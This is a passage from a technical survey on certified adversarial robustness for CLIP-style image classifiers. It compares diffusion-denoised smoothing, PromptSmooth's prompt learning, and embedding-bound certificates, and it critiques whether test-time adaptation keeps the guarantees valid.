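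Choi and colleagues instead used a text-to-image model, which was trained on many kinds of captioned pictures. Their denoiser comes from DeepFloyd-IF, which generates a 64 × 64 image from text and then enlarges it with separate super-resolution models. They could not use Stable Diffusion because it removes noise from a compressed representation, while smoothing adds noise to the pixels. They chose the model that enlarges images to 256 × 256 because they expected it to preserve an image's content rather than invent new content.

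The super-resolution model that Choi and colleagues use takes a noisy large image, an enlarged copy of the small image with its own noise, a timestep for each image, and text.

1. They find the timestep t that matches σ by the equation above and scale the noisy copy by √α_t.
2. They put this same scaled copy into both image inputs, since there is no separate small image.
3. They give the first input the timestep t and the second the later timestep 1.8t, as if it contained more noise than it does.
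4. They use the task's usual template as the text, with the class name left blank.
5. The model predicts the noise in one step, and they subtract it from the noisy copy. CLIP classifies the result.

The third step compensates for a mismatch in the second input. In training, this input was an enlarged small picture, which contains little fine detail apart from its added noise. A noisy copy at full resolution contains much more. Choi and colleagues explain that a later timestep makes the model discount this excess detail. At σ = 0.25, the correction raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 25.2% to 29.6%. At σ = 0.50 and a radius of 1.0, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.6%.

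Choi and colleagues chose the factor of 1.8 by measuring CLIP's accuracy on a small subset of ImageNet, then used it for every dataset. This one setting therefore relied on labelled pictures, although they describe their method as needing no data.

### Adapting the pipeline to a list of classes

Choi and colleagues also adapt the denoiser and CLIP to the user's class names, again without real pictures of the classes.

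The text-to-image model first generates one picture per class from the class prompt. The denoiser then trains on these pictures for 500 steps with DreamBooth, which links a set of images to a meaningless word, here "sks". This word fills the blank in the template. The training objective combines the usual error in predicting noise with CLIP's classification error on the denoised pictures. Finally, both of CLIP's encoders are fine-tuned to classify the denoised pictures correctly while the denoiser stays frozen.

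Without adaptation, the same denoiser and image encoder can serve any prompt set. The system can run an image's noisy copies through both once, store the embeddings, and reuse them for new prompts, as in cached OVC. For CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, 10,000 embeddings would take up about 10 MB at two bytes per number. Choi and colleagues do not report trying this. The denoiser's text would have to stay fixed when the user's prompts change. Their template for food pictures, for example, describes the image as "a type of food", so a cache for general use would need a neutral text.

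Adaptation ties the pipeline to one list of classes. A new list requires new pictures and new training, which changes both the denoiser and the image encoder and makes the old embeddings useless. A user who only rewords the prompts for the same classes can keep the existing embeddings, as long as the adapted text encoder processes the new wording. An adapted pipeline would still give valid certificates on an unrelated list, but Choi and colleagues report no test of its accuracy there.

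### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Choi and colleagues tested the adapted pipeline with CLIP's ViT-B/32 model on about 500 images from each of 12 datasets. They certified with 10,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001, using σ = 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.50 for a radius of 1.0. For comparison, they attacked both their pipeline and TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP from 2023, with 100 steps of l2 PGD. When attacking their pipeline, they computed gradients through the denoiser and averaged over 32 noisy copies. All figures are percentages.

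| Dataset | TeCoA, attacked, 0.5 | Choi, attacked, 0.5 | Choi, certified, 0.5 | TeCoA, attacked, 1.0 | Choi, attacked, 1.0 | Choi, certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL (objects) | 59.4 | 80.4 | 66.0 | 21.2 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Caltech (objects) | 56.2 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 33.9 | 64.1 | 55.8 |
| Pets | 51.2 | 68.6 | 60.8 | 23.2 | 59.6 | 46.5 |
| Food | 32.9 | 59.0 | 45.7 | 10.3 | 47.3 | 28.9 |
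| Flowers | 33.5 | 45.2 | 34.9 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| SUN (scenes) | 29.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 | 11.0 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Cars | 12.5 | 33.2 | 28.4 | 2.8 | 27.0 | 18.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 18.8 | 29.7 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 24.9 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | 26.0 | 42.6 | 34.2 | 12.3 | 31.4 | 20.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.6 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 4.2 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
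| CropDisease | 2.2 | 11.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

The pipeline's certified accuracy exceeds TeCoA's accuracy under attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except ISIC at a radius of 1.0. This is strong evidence because TeCoA's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, while the pipeline's are lower bounds. The comparison does not include FARE or any later fine-tuning method.

The certificates prove very little for the last three datasets. EuroSAT has ten classes of similar size, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 10% at every radius. The pipeline reaches 11.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 5.0% at 1.0. EuroSAT's images are also enlarged from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 pixels, so a radius of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.125 at the original resolution.

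Choi and colleagues add the noise before CLIP's normalisation, so their radii are on the 0–1 brightness scale, and a given radius guarantees much more than the same number in Nirala and colleagues' curves. Their radii are still smaller than the 1.52 needed to cover every l∞ attack with a limit of 1/255. On ImageNet, certified accuracy had already fallen to 15.4% at a radius of 1.25.

The pipeline's accuracy on clean images stays close to CLIP's. Averaged over the first eight datasets in the table, CLIP classified 70.3% of images correctly, the pipeline 69.6% at σ = 0.25, and TeCoA 65.7%. But when the vote among 100 noisy copies was unclear, Choi and colleagues used the unsmoothed pipeline's answer, which has no guarantee. Certified accuracy at radius 0, which counts abstentions as errors, was 66.1% at σ = 0.25 and 59.8% at σ = 0.50.

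### How much the denoiser and the adaptation contribute

Most of the improvement comes from the denoiser rather than the adaptation. The table gives CLIP's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, with different denoisers.

| Denoiser | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 0.50, radius 0 | σ = 0.50, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Text-to-image model, blank class name | 50.8 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 17.6 |
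| Text-to-image model, adapted | 53.4 | 34.2 | 46.0 | 20.6 |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 49.8 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 19.8 |

Even without adaptation, the text-to-image model nearly matches a denoiser trained on ImageNet. With 500 test images, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the two denoisers are practically equal at a radius of 0.5. Choi and colleagues compared them only on ImageNet, where the specialised one should do best. They did not measure how much worse the ImageNet denoiser would do on satellite images or skin lesions.

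The results without adaptation, which are the relevant ones for a user who often changes the class list, cover four datasets. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 29.6% on ImageNet, 55.2% on STL, 28.3% on SUN and 43.6% on Food. This is higher than TeCoA's accuracy under attack on ImageNet and Food, but not on STL or SUN. At a radius of 1.0, the pipeline's certified accuracy is higher than TeCoA's accuracy under attack on all four.

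Adaptation adds 10.8 percentage points on STL at a radius of 0.5, but only 2.1 on Food. The whole gain on STL comes from fine-tuning the denoiser, while nearly all of the gain on Food comes from fine-tuning CLIP. Fine-tuning the denoiser on pictures of the classes apparently helps only if its training includes a classification term, which rewards output that CLIP can recognise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, fine-tuning the denoiser with this term raised the average certified radius from 0.277 to 0.292, while fine-tuning without it slightly reduced the average to 0.270.

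Generating four pictures per class instead of one, and adapting both networks, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 only slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%.

CLIP's accuracy also limits the results. The same adapted method certified 50.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 when used with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. That network classifies 74.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 58.2% for zero-shot CLIP.

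### What the denoiser costs

Certifying one image takes about four minutes with 10,000 noisy copies on a cluster of four Nvidia A100 graphics cards. Each copy takes about 70 times as long as Nirala and colleagues measured for the same encoder without a denoiser, even though they used slower hardware. Certifying 500 images takes about 33 hours, and using 100,000 copies per image would take ten times as long.

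With 10,000 copies, the largest radius that sampling allows at σ = 0.25 is 0.80.

A vote without a certificate is much faster. The table shows its running time and ImageNet accuracy for different numbers of noisy copies. The accuracies under attack are for a radius of 1.0.

| Noisy copies | Seconds per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 58.0% | 26.0% |
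| 100 | 1.39 | 56.2% | 31.4% |
| 400 | 5.14 | 54.2% | 35.2% |

Clean accuracy falls as the number of copies rises, probably because of how unclear votes are handled. When a vote is unclear, the answer comes from the unsmoothed pipeline, which is more accurate on clean images. With only 25 copies, more votes are unclear, so more of the answers come from that pipeline.

Adaptation takes extra time for every new list of classes. Generating a picture takes about two minutes on one A100, so ten classes take 20 minutes and ImageNet's 1,000 classes take about 33 hours. Fine-tuning for ImageNet then takes another 50 minutes on four GPUs. Caching would let many prompt sets share the computation needed for certification, but only if the user skips adaptation. Learning prompts on noisy images avoids the need for a denoiser.

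### Fine-tuning the classifier for denoised images

Denoised images differ from the clean images the classifier was trained on. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised training images and raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. But some denoised images no longer show the original object, and training on those teaches the classifier to label them as if they did.

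In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) make several noisy copies of each training picture, denoise them, and train only on the copies that the current classifier labels correctly. If it labels none correctly, they keep the one with the highest score for the correct class. A second loss term adds adversarial perturbations, but only for pictures whose denoised copies are all classified correctly. Without this restriction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00 fell to 11.2%, close to random guessing.

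Their ImageNet classifier started from a CLIP-style image encoder trained by the OpenCLIP project, and fine-tuning changed only about 1% of its weights. With the same denoiser as Carlini and colleagues, certified accuracy rose from 71.1% to 71.9% at a radius of 0.5 and from 29.5% to 39.4% at 2.0. The larger gain at the larger radius makes sense, because heavier noise causes more hallucinations.

This classifier had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 fixed classes, so it is not zero-shot. The selection rule also needs the correct label of every training image. A user could apply it to CLIP with a fixed prompt set, but the encoder would then specialise in those classes, as in Choi and colleagues' adaptation. Training that keeps a denoised image's embedding close to the clean image's embedding would not need class labels. *Feature-Space Smoothing* takes a related approach, adding a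 small denoiser before a frozen CLIP-type encoder and a correction to the embedding after it.

*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) also combines randomized smoothing with fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a network. Later papers still use diffusion denoisers. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests them with general-purpose vision models on tasks other than classification, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised and clean images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images, but still builds its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier.

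## Learning the prompts on noisy images

Prompt learning helps CLIP recognise noisy images by adjusting the text embeddings instead of denoising the image. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) applies it to certification for medical versions of CLIP. Medical images are scarce and often private, so retraining an encoder or training a diffusion model on them is rarely practical. One version of the method learns prompts in advance from a few labelled images, and the other adjusts the prompts to each test image. The second version produces the largest reported radii, but the smoothing theorem does not cover it.

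### Vectors in place of words

CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of a prompt into a vector and then processes the sequence of vectors. In "An H&E image patch of tumor" (H&E is a tissue stain), everything before "tumor" is the template. PromptSmooth replaces the template's word vectors with five learned ones:

v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ v₅ [class name].

Training can give these vectors any values, including values that match no word. Both encoders stay frozen. CoOp, a 2022 method by Zhou and co-authors, learns prompts for CLIP in this way, but on clean images.

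New prompts can help because noise shifts the image embeddings, and a boundary that separates clean embeddings well may separate noisy ones poorly. But if the image encoder gives noisy images of two classes the same embeddings, no set of prompts can separate them.

The few-shot version uses 16 labelled images per class. It adds noise ε to each training image x_n and minimises the average of

−log P(y_n | x_n + ε),

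where P is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class y_n. Training passes over the images 50 times with several noise levels, so one set of vectors serves them all.

The zero-shot version has only the test image x, without a label. It makes 100 noisy copies, averages CLIP's class probabilities over them to get q₁, ..., q_K, and takes one gradient step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy

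H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. CERTIFY then uses the adjusted prompts to classify 10,000 noisy copies and counts the votes. The idea for adjusting the prompts comes from test-time prompt tuning, which the 2025 survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* describes as the first method for adapting vision-language models at test time. That method averages the model's predictions on randomly altered views of the image, such as crops, using only the confident predictions.

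The two versions also work together. The combined method starts from the few-shot prompts and then takes the gradient step for each test image.

### Results on tissue images and X-rays

Hussein and colleagues tested PLIP and Quilt, which are trained on microscope images of tissue, and MedCLIP, which is trained on X-rays. They used six datasets and certified 500 random test images from each, with α = 0.001 and radii on the 0–1 brightness scale. The table gives PLIP's certified accuracy (%) on KatherColon, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes.

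| Method | Radius 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 49.4 | 38.2 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| CoOp, learned on clean images | 66.7 | 56.0 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 48.2 | 39.2 | 31.0 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion smoothing | 57.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| PromptSmooth, zero-shot | 53.4 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
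| PromptSmooth, few-shot | 78.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| PromptSmooth, combined | 81.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

Each figure comes from the best of four noise levels σ (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) for that radius. This is common practice, but no single smoothed classifier achieves a whole row of figures, because each classifier uses one σ, which the user has to choose in advance.

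CoOp and few-shot PromptSmooth both learn from labelled images, so comparing them shows most clearly what the noisy training images contribute. At a radius of 0.5, learning on noisy images raises certified accuracy from 16.4% to 52.2%. Few-shot PromptSmooth also beats diffusion smoothing by 11 points at that radius, but the two are practically equal from 0.75 onward. Part of its lead at small radii probably comes from the 144 labelled images it learned from, because the diffusion baseline apparently used hand-written prompts. Hussein and colleagues do not report results for diffusion smoothing with learned prompts.

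With nine classes of similar size, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of about 11% at every radius in the table. The repeated 11.0% for hand-written prompts matches this pattern. PLIP's clean accuracy at that noise level is also 11.0%, so the noise apparently makes the model assign every image to one class. Diffusion smoothing's 16.0% at a radius of 1.5 is only slightly better than a constant answer.

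On RSNA Pneumonia, a set of chest X-rays in three classes, chance is about 33%. The combined method reaches 40.8% at a radius of 0.1, but only 33.4% at 0.5 and 32.0% at 0.75. It leads diffusion smoothing by 31 points at 0.75, but diffusion smoothing gets only 1.0% there, far worse than a constant answer would. On the two-class COVID dataset, where chance is 50%, the combined method does better at small radii, with 68.4% at 0.25, but falls to 52.6% at 0.75.

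PromptSmooth is fast because it adds no network in front of CLIP. The table gives the reported times on one Nvidia A100 graphics card. The last column assumes training happens once per dataset.

| Method | Training | Certifying one image | Total for 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 8 h 47 min | 17 s | 11 h |
| Diffusion smoothing | none | 4 min 40 s | 39 h |
| PromptSmooth | 40 s | 1.9 s | 17 min |

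### Which classifier the certificate covers

The smoothing theorem compares the votes of one base classifier around x with the votes of the same classifier around x + δ. The zero-shot and combined versions have no such single classifier, because the prompts depend on the image. Write V(x) for the prompts learned from image x, and g_V for the smoothed classifier with prompts V. CERTIFY counts votes with V(x) held fixed, so for every δ shorter than the radius it proves

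g_V(x)(x + δ) = g_V(x)(x).

When the perturbed image arrives, however, the system learns new prompts from it and answers with g_V(x+δ). A user therefore needs a different guarantee:

g_V(x+δ)(x + δ) = g_V(x)(x).

The theorem doesn't imply this. The certificate would be useful if the system could learn prompts from the clean image and keep them for every altered version. But a system under attack never sees the clean image, so it learns its prompts from whatever the attacker sends.

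This objection is an inference from the algorithm, and Hussein and colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print. None of the three reviewers raised it in the published conference reviews. One reviewer asked which attacks the method resists, and Hussein and colleagues replied by restating Cohen and colleagues' result, which covers every attack within the certified radius. That reply is correct for a classifier with fixed prompts. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review article, describes PromptSmooth's accuracy under noise and its low computational overhead but does not discuss the guarantee.

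### Why the votes become nearly unanimous

The zero-shot step lowers the entropy of CLIP's average prediction over noisy copies of an image. This entropy can be high because each prediction is spread across classes, or because CLIP assigns high probability to different classes for different copies. For example, if CLIP gives one copy a 100% probability of "cat" and another a 100% probability of "dog", each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is 50% for each class, the highest entropy two classes can have. Lowering the entropy of the average therefore pushes CLIP towards predicting the same class for every copy, and CERTIFY measures this agreement.

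The step takes no account of whether the leading class is correct. With two classes and an average probability q for "cat", the slope of the entropy is

dH/dq = log((1 − q)/q),

which is negative when q is above one half and positive when it is below. Reducing the entropy raises the probability of "cat" if "cat" leads and lowers it if "dog" leads. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) likewise observes that the usual method mainly raises the probability of the class already on top.

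Researchers who adapt models to batches of unlabelled images try to prevent the model from giving every image the same label. *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) points out that a model can minimise entropy trivially this way, even if the label is arbitrary, and *CAMA* (2026) proposes an objective that keeps predictions diverse across a batch. In PromptSmooth, the batch consists of copies of one image, so the goal is to give them all the same label.

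The KatherColon results fit this account. At the noise level used for the 0.5 and 0.75 columns, adding the zero-shot step to the few-shot prompts raises clean accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.6%, but it raises certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 from 35.6% to 73.2%. The share of correctly classified images with a certified radius of at least 0.75 rises from 47% to 96%. On PanNuke, a two-class tissue dataset, the combined method's certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every radius in the table (for example, both are 65.2% at a radius of 1.5).

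A radius of 0.75 requires at least 9,997 of the 10,000 votes to agree at σ = 0.25, and about 94% of them at σ = 0.5. Hussein and colleagues' table does not give the noise level used for each figure.

### Two certificates that contradict each other

Two nearly identical images show how the certificates can fail. Suppose the margin of "cat" over "dog" has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across noisy copies of the first image. "Cat" then wins 52% of the votes, and at σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.0125, ignoring sampling error. The second image is equally far from the boundary on the other side, so "dog" wins 52% of its votes. If the boundary is flat, the two images are only 0.025 apart.

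If the gradient step favours the leading class by 0.06 in each case, the first image's mean margin becomes 0.061, "cat" wins 99.9% of its votes, and the radius grows to 0.76. The second image gets the answer "dog" with the same radius. Each certificate appears to guarantee that the other image gets the same answer, but the system gives them different answers.

Moving each of the two text embeddings by 0.03 is enough for this, which is much less than the typical distance of 0.2 between similar templates. Whether one gradient step moves them that far depends on the model and the image. Even without a near-unanimous vote, the step produces a contradiction if it enlarges both radii beyond 0.025.

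In this example, the step enlarges the reported radius by a factor of about 60, but the system's answer still changes where the leading class does, about 0.0125 from each image. Real images with a clear majority may be much safer, and some of the published radii may hold. But without a proof, the combined method's 74.8% at a radius of 0.5 is not a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy under attack. Only an attack on the full system, including the gradient step, would show how far the accuracy can fall, and Hussein and colleagues report none.

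### The same problem with noise levels

The problem was already known from methods that choose the noise level separately for each image. An image far from any boundary tolerates more noise and could have a larger radius, while one near a boundary needs less noise to keep its correct class. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) therefore searched for the σ that gives each image the largest radius.

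Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the resulting certificates can be false. In their counterexample, images are points in a plane, and the base classifier outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), it outputs 0 for almost any noisy copy, so the search keeps increasing σ and reaches a certified radius well above 50. The ball of that radius around (50, 0) contains the origin. At the origin, however, the search starts from σ = 0.25 and reduces it, and the smoothed classifier outputs 1.

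They also worked out how much σ may vary if the proof accounts for its variation. For colour images of 256 × 256 pixels, their worst-case analysis cannot certify anything between two points if the noise level at the second is just 1% lower than at the first. The 1% figure does not carry over to prompts, for which no comparable analysis seems to exist.

In a later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues accept that the standard certificate does not cover a classifier tailored to each input, and they add a memory that stores every certified image with its answer and radius. If a new image falls inside the ball of that radius around a stored image, it gets the stored answer. The system also shrinks any new ball that would overlap a stored ball with a different answer. They never found overlapping balls with different answers in their experiments. This is weak reassurance, because two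 ordinary photographs lie much further apart than these radii and nobody was searching for nearby images that would cause a conflict.

The memory would make PromptSmooth's certificates consistent too, but it is poorly suited to a hospital. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the answers would then depend on the order in which images arrive, and that every device would have to share the same memory. An attacker who submits an altered scan first could cause the real scan that follows to get the wrong answer.

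### Adaptation that the proof covers

Few-shot prompts avoid the problem because their training ends before testing begins. The same prompt vectors are used for x and every x + δ, so there is one base classifier and the ordinary theorem applies. The certified accuracies in the KatherColon table are therefore valid in the few-shot row, but not in the zero-shot and combined rows.

A system can also adapt at test time if the proof counts everything it learns from the image. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, prove a certificate for procedures that look at an image several times, each time through fresh noise, and let earlier looks influence later ones. If look i uses noise with standard deviation σ_i, the usual radius formula holds with σ replaced by

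σ_eff = 1 / √(Σ 1/σ_i²).

The proof uses results from differential privacy, a theory of how much noisy outputs reveal about their input. Averaging 100 noisy copies cuts the noise to a tenth, so an attacker's small change becomes ten times as large relative to the noise meant to hide it.

PromptSmooth would have to repeat its whole procedure for each vote, learning prompts from 100 fresh noisy copies and then classifying one more. Each vote would therefore use 101 noisy copies, so σ_eff = σ/√101. At σ = 0.25, σ_eff is 0.025, and the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify falls from 0.80 to 0.08. Each image would need about a million noisy copies instead of about 10,000, along with 10,000 gradient steps. Learning from a single copy would shrink the radius by only 29% for the same share of votes, since σ_eff would be σ/√2.

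Another option is to learn the prompts separately for each noisy copy, using only that copy. The prompts then depend only on x + ε, so learning and classifying together form one fixed base classifier, and the ordinary theorem applies with the full σ. A denoiser can process each noisy copy separately for the same reason. However, lowering the entropy of one copy's prediction mostly strengthens the class that already leads, which rarely changes the vote. PromptSmooth's large gain comes from sharing information between the copies, which the ordinary proof does not allow.

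Adaptation that keeps the certificate valid has brought smaller gains so far. Lyu and colleagues used a first noisy view of the image to mask its unimportant parts. For attacks limited in the l∞ norm, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theory to a diffusion model that removes noise over several steps with guidance from the noisy image.

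### What becomes of the open vocabulary

With learned prompts, the user no longer writes the template. The class name is still an ordinary word, but the vectors in front of it need not correspond to any phrase, so the user cannot read or edit them. Few-shot PromptSmooth also needs labelled images of the classes, so its classifier is not strictly zero-shot. Zero-shot PromptSmooth starts from the user's words and needs no labels, but its certificates do not hold for the system the user runs.

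If all classes share their learned vectors, a user can add a class at once by putting its name after those vectors, and CERTIFY can handle the resulting fixed classifier like any other. The paper's equations give each class its own vectors, so a new class would need labelled images and more training. But the settings in Hussein and colleagues' published code suggest that the released prompts use five vectors shared by all classes.

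Hussein and colleagues report no test of accuracy on class names that were absent from training. Zhou and co-authors found in a 2022 follow-up to CoOp that context learned on some classes of a dataset did not generalise well to its other classes. Their remedy, CoCoOp, uses a small network to adjust the context to each image. It could be combined with smoothing, provided that the network receives only the noisy copy of the image. *BiomedCoOp* (2025) uses descriptions written by language models to learn medical prompts that generalise better, and reports gains on 11 datasets. Those tests measure ordinary accuracy, so they do not show how well such prompts work on noisy images.

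Synonyms cause the same difficulty even when the list of diagnoses doesn't change. *PathLang* cites earlier work which reports that, in medicine, one diagnosis is routinely described with different synonyms, tissue descriptions and levels of detail. Few-shot training fits the vectors to one name per class, so a pathologist who types a different name gets a classifier that the training did not optimise.

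Recertifying such a classifier is cheap, because PromptSmooth leaves the image encoder unchanged and cached OVC therefore works for learned prompts too.

A hand-written prompt can also account for noise. When Hussein and colleagues used "An H&E noisy image patch of" instead of "An H&E image patch of" in the zero-shot version, their reported accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 31% to 35%. The difference is small, and these figures include the test-time step, so they are not valid certified accuracies. But adding "noisy" to a fixed template requires no labelled images and does not weaken the proof.

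## Bounding how far the image embedding can move

Majority-vote certificates require a prompt set from the start, because a noisy copy of the image can't be assigned to a class until the classes are defined. The alternative is to prove once, from the image alone, that its embedding stays close to the clean value under every small perturbation. This bound can then be used to derive a radius for any prompts that arrive later. A provider could store a few kilobytes per image instead of the 100,000 embeddings that cached OVC needs. Such proofs exist, but they give small radii for text prompts because CLIP separates classes by small differences in cosine similarity.

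### Smoothing a vector instead of a vote

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends smoothing to networks whose output is not a class. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Suppose the ball of radius R around the smoothed output for x contains more than half of the noisy outputs for each perturbed image within a given distance of x. The smallest ball for any such image then has a radius of at most R. It must overlap the ball around the smoothed output for x, because it contains at least half of that image's noisy outputs and the other ball contains more than half. The two smoothed outputs are therefore at most 2R apart.

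This bound is loose for CLIP, whose noisy embeddings scatter widely. If they lie about 0.4 from their centre, the bound on how far the centre can move is at least 0.8, which is more than the distance of 0.63 between two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, used the average instead:

f̄(x) = average of f(x + ε) over ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

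They prove that if every f(x) has unit length, f̄ moves by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, for each unit of perturbation. They represent each class by a prototype, the average of the embeddings of a few labelled images, and assign an image to the class with the nearest prototype. The image's certified radius is the distance from f̄(x) to the nearest class boundary, divided by 0.80/σ.

The formula they print for that distance contains an error. For prototypes c₁ and c₂, the distance from a point g to the boundary is

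(‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

but both their theorem and their algorithm square the denominator. For a point exactly on its own prototype, the printed version gives a distance of 1/2 however close the other prototype is. It overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart, as most pairs of CLIP prompts are.

*RetrievalGuard* (2022) proves a similar bound for image search. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses a smoothed encoder to bound the scores of few-shot classifiers that combine image and text embeddings.

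### A guaranteed cosine with the clean embedding

*Feature-Space Smoothing*, by Xia, Ding and colleagues, also averages the encoder's output but bounds an angle. It defines the Gaussian robustness score of an image as

S = ½ (1 + average cosine between f(x + ε) and f(x)).

S is 1 if noise never changes the embedding and 0.5 if the noisy embeddings are, on average, at right angles to the clean one. The main theorem states that, for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖/σ below Φ⁻¹(S),

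cos(f̄(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖/σ) − 1.

For S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of norm 0.25, the calculation is as follows:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645.
2. Subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.145.
3. Φ(1.145) = 0.874.
4. 2 × 0.874 − 1 = 0.748.

The averaged embedding of the perturbed image therefore has a cosine of at least 0.748 with the clean embedding, so the angle between them is at most about 42°. With no perturbation, the lower bound on the cosine is 0.90, because noise alone moves the embedding. At a perturbation norm of 0.5, it is 0.48.

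The guarantee bounds how far the averaged embedding of the perturbed image can be from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. If the bound is tight enough to determine the class, the smoothed system assigns the perturbed image the same class that the original CLIP assigns the clean one, which ordinary smoothing does not guarantee.

### From the embedding to an answer

Suppose that an image embedding has a cosine of 0.30 with the prompt for "cat" and 0.25 with the prompt for "dog", and that the two prompts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. These are plausible values for CLIP. The distance between the prompts is √(2 − 1.6) = 0.632. Dividing the margin by this distance gives

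m = 0.05 / 0.632 = 0.079.

This is the distance from the image embedding to the flat boundary between the two classes. The largest cosine that the embedding can have with any unit vector on the boundary is γ = √(1 − m²) = 0.9969, which corresponds to an angle of 4.5°. A perturbed embedding that stays closer than this keeps the answer "cat", so *Feature-Space Smoothing* obtains the radius

σ [Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)],

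where γ comes from the rival with the nearest boundary.

In the example, the radius is positive only if S exceeds (1 + 0.9969)/2 = 0.9984, which requires the noisy embeddings to have an average cosine of almost 0.997 with the clean one. The image with S = 0.95, whose embedding was certified to stay within 42°, therefore gets no certificate for "cat".

### The Gaussian Smoothness Booster

To raise S without retraining the encoder, Xia and colleagues add two small networks, which they call the Gaussian Smoothness Booster. A denoiser with about ten million parameters cleans the noisy image before the encoder receives it. A mapper then adds a learned correction to the embedding.

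The denoiser is trained first, with one loss term that penalises pixel errors and another that rewards a high cosine similarity between the embeddings of the denoised and clean images. The mapper's loss also rewards this similarity. A second term keeps the means and standard deviations of the embeddings close to the original ones, and a third penalises any adjustment when there is no noise. Training uses no labels or prompts, so the boosted encoder can be used with any prompt set. The theorem still applies with the denoiser and mapper added because they receive only the noisy copy and the noise level.

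The table gives the average radius within which the cosine is guaranteed to stay above 0.5. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are later models of the same kind as CLIP. Training used 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes, and testing used 2,500 other images from the same classes.

| Encoder | σ = 0.25, original | σ = 0.25, boosted | σ = 0.50, original | σ = 0.50, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
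| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The booster raises the S corresponding to CLIP's average radius at σ = 0.25 from roughly 0.87 to roughly 0.96, which is still far from the score required in the cat example. A cosine of 0.5 also allows the embedding to turn by 60°, far more than the 4.5° between the cat image and its boundary.

### Certificates on ImageNet used a trained head

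Xia and colleagues also report certified classification on ImageNet, where their method matches ordinary smoothing. A single-layer head, trained for one epoch on the labelled images of the 50 classes, converted each embedding into a new vector and compared it with 50 learned class prototypes. These classifiers used no text prompts and were not zero-shot. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.50, and every row uses the booster.

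| Encoder | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
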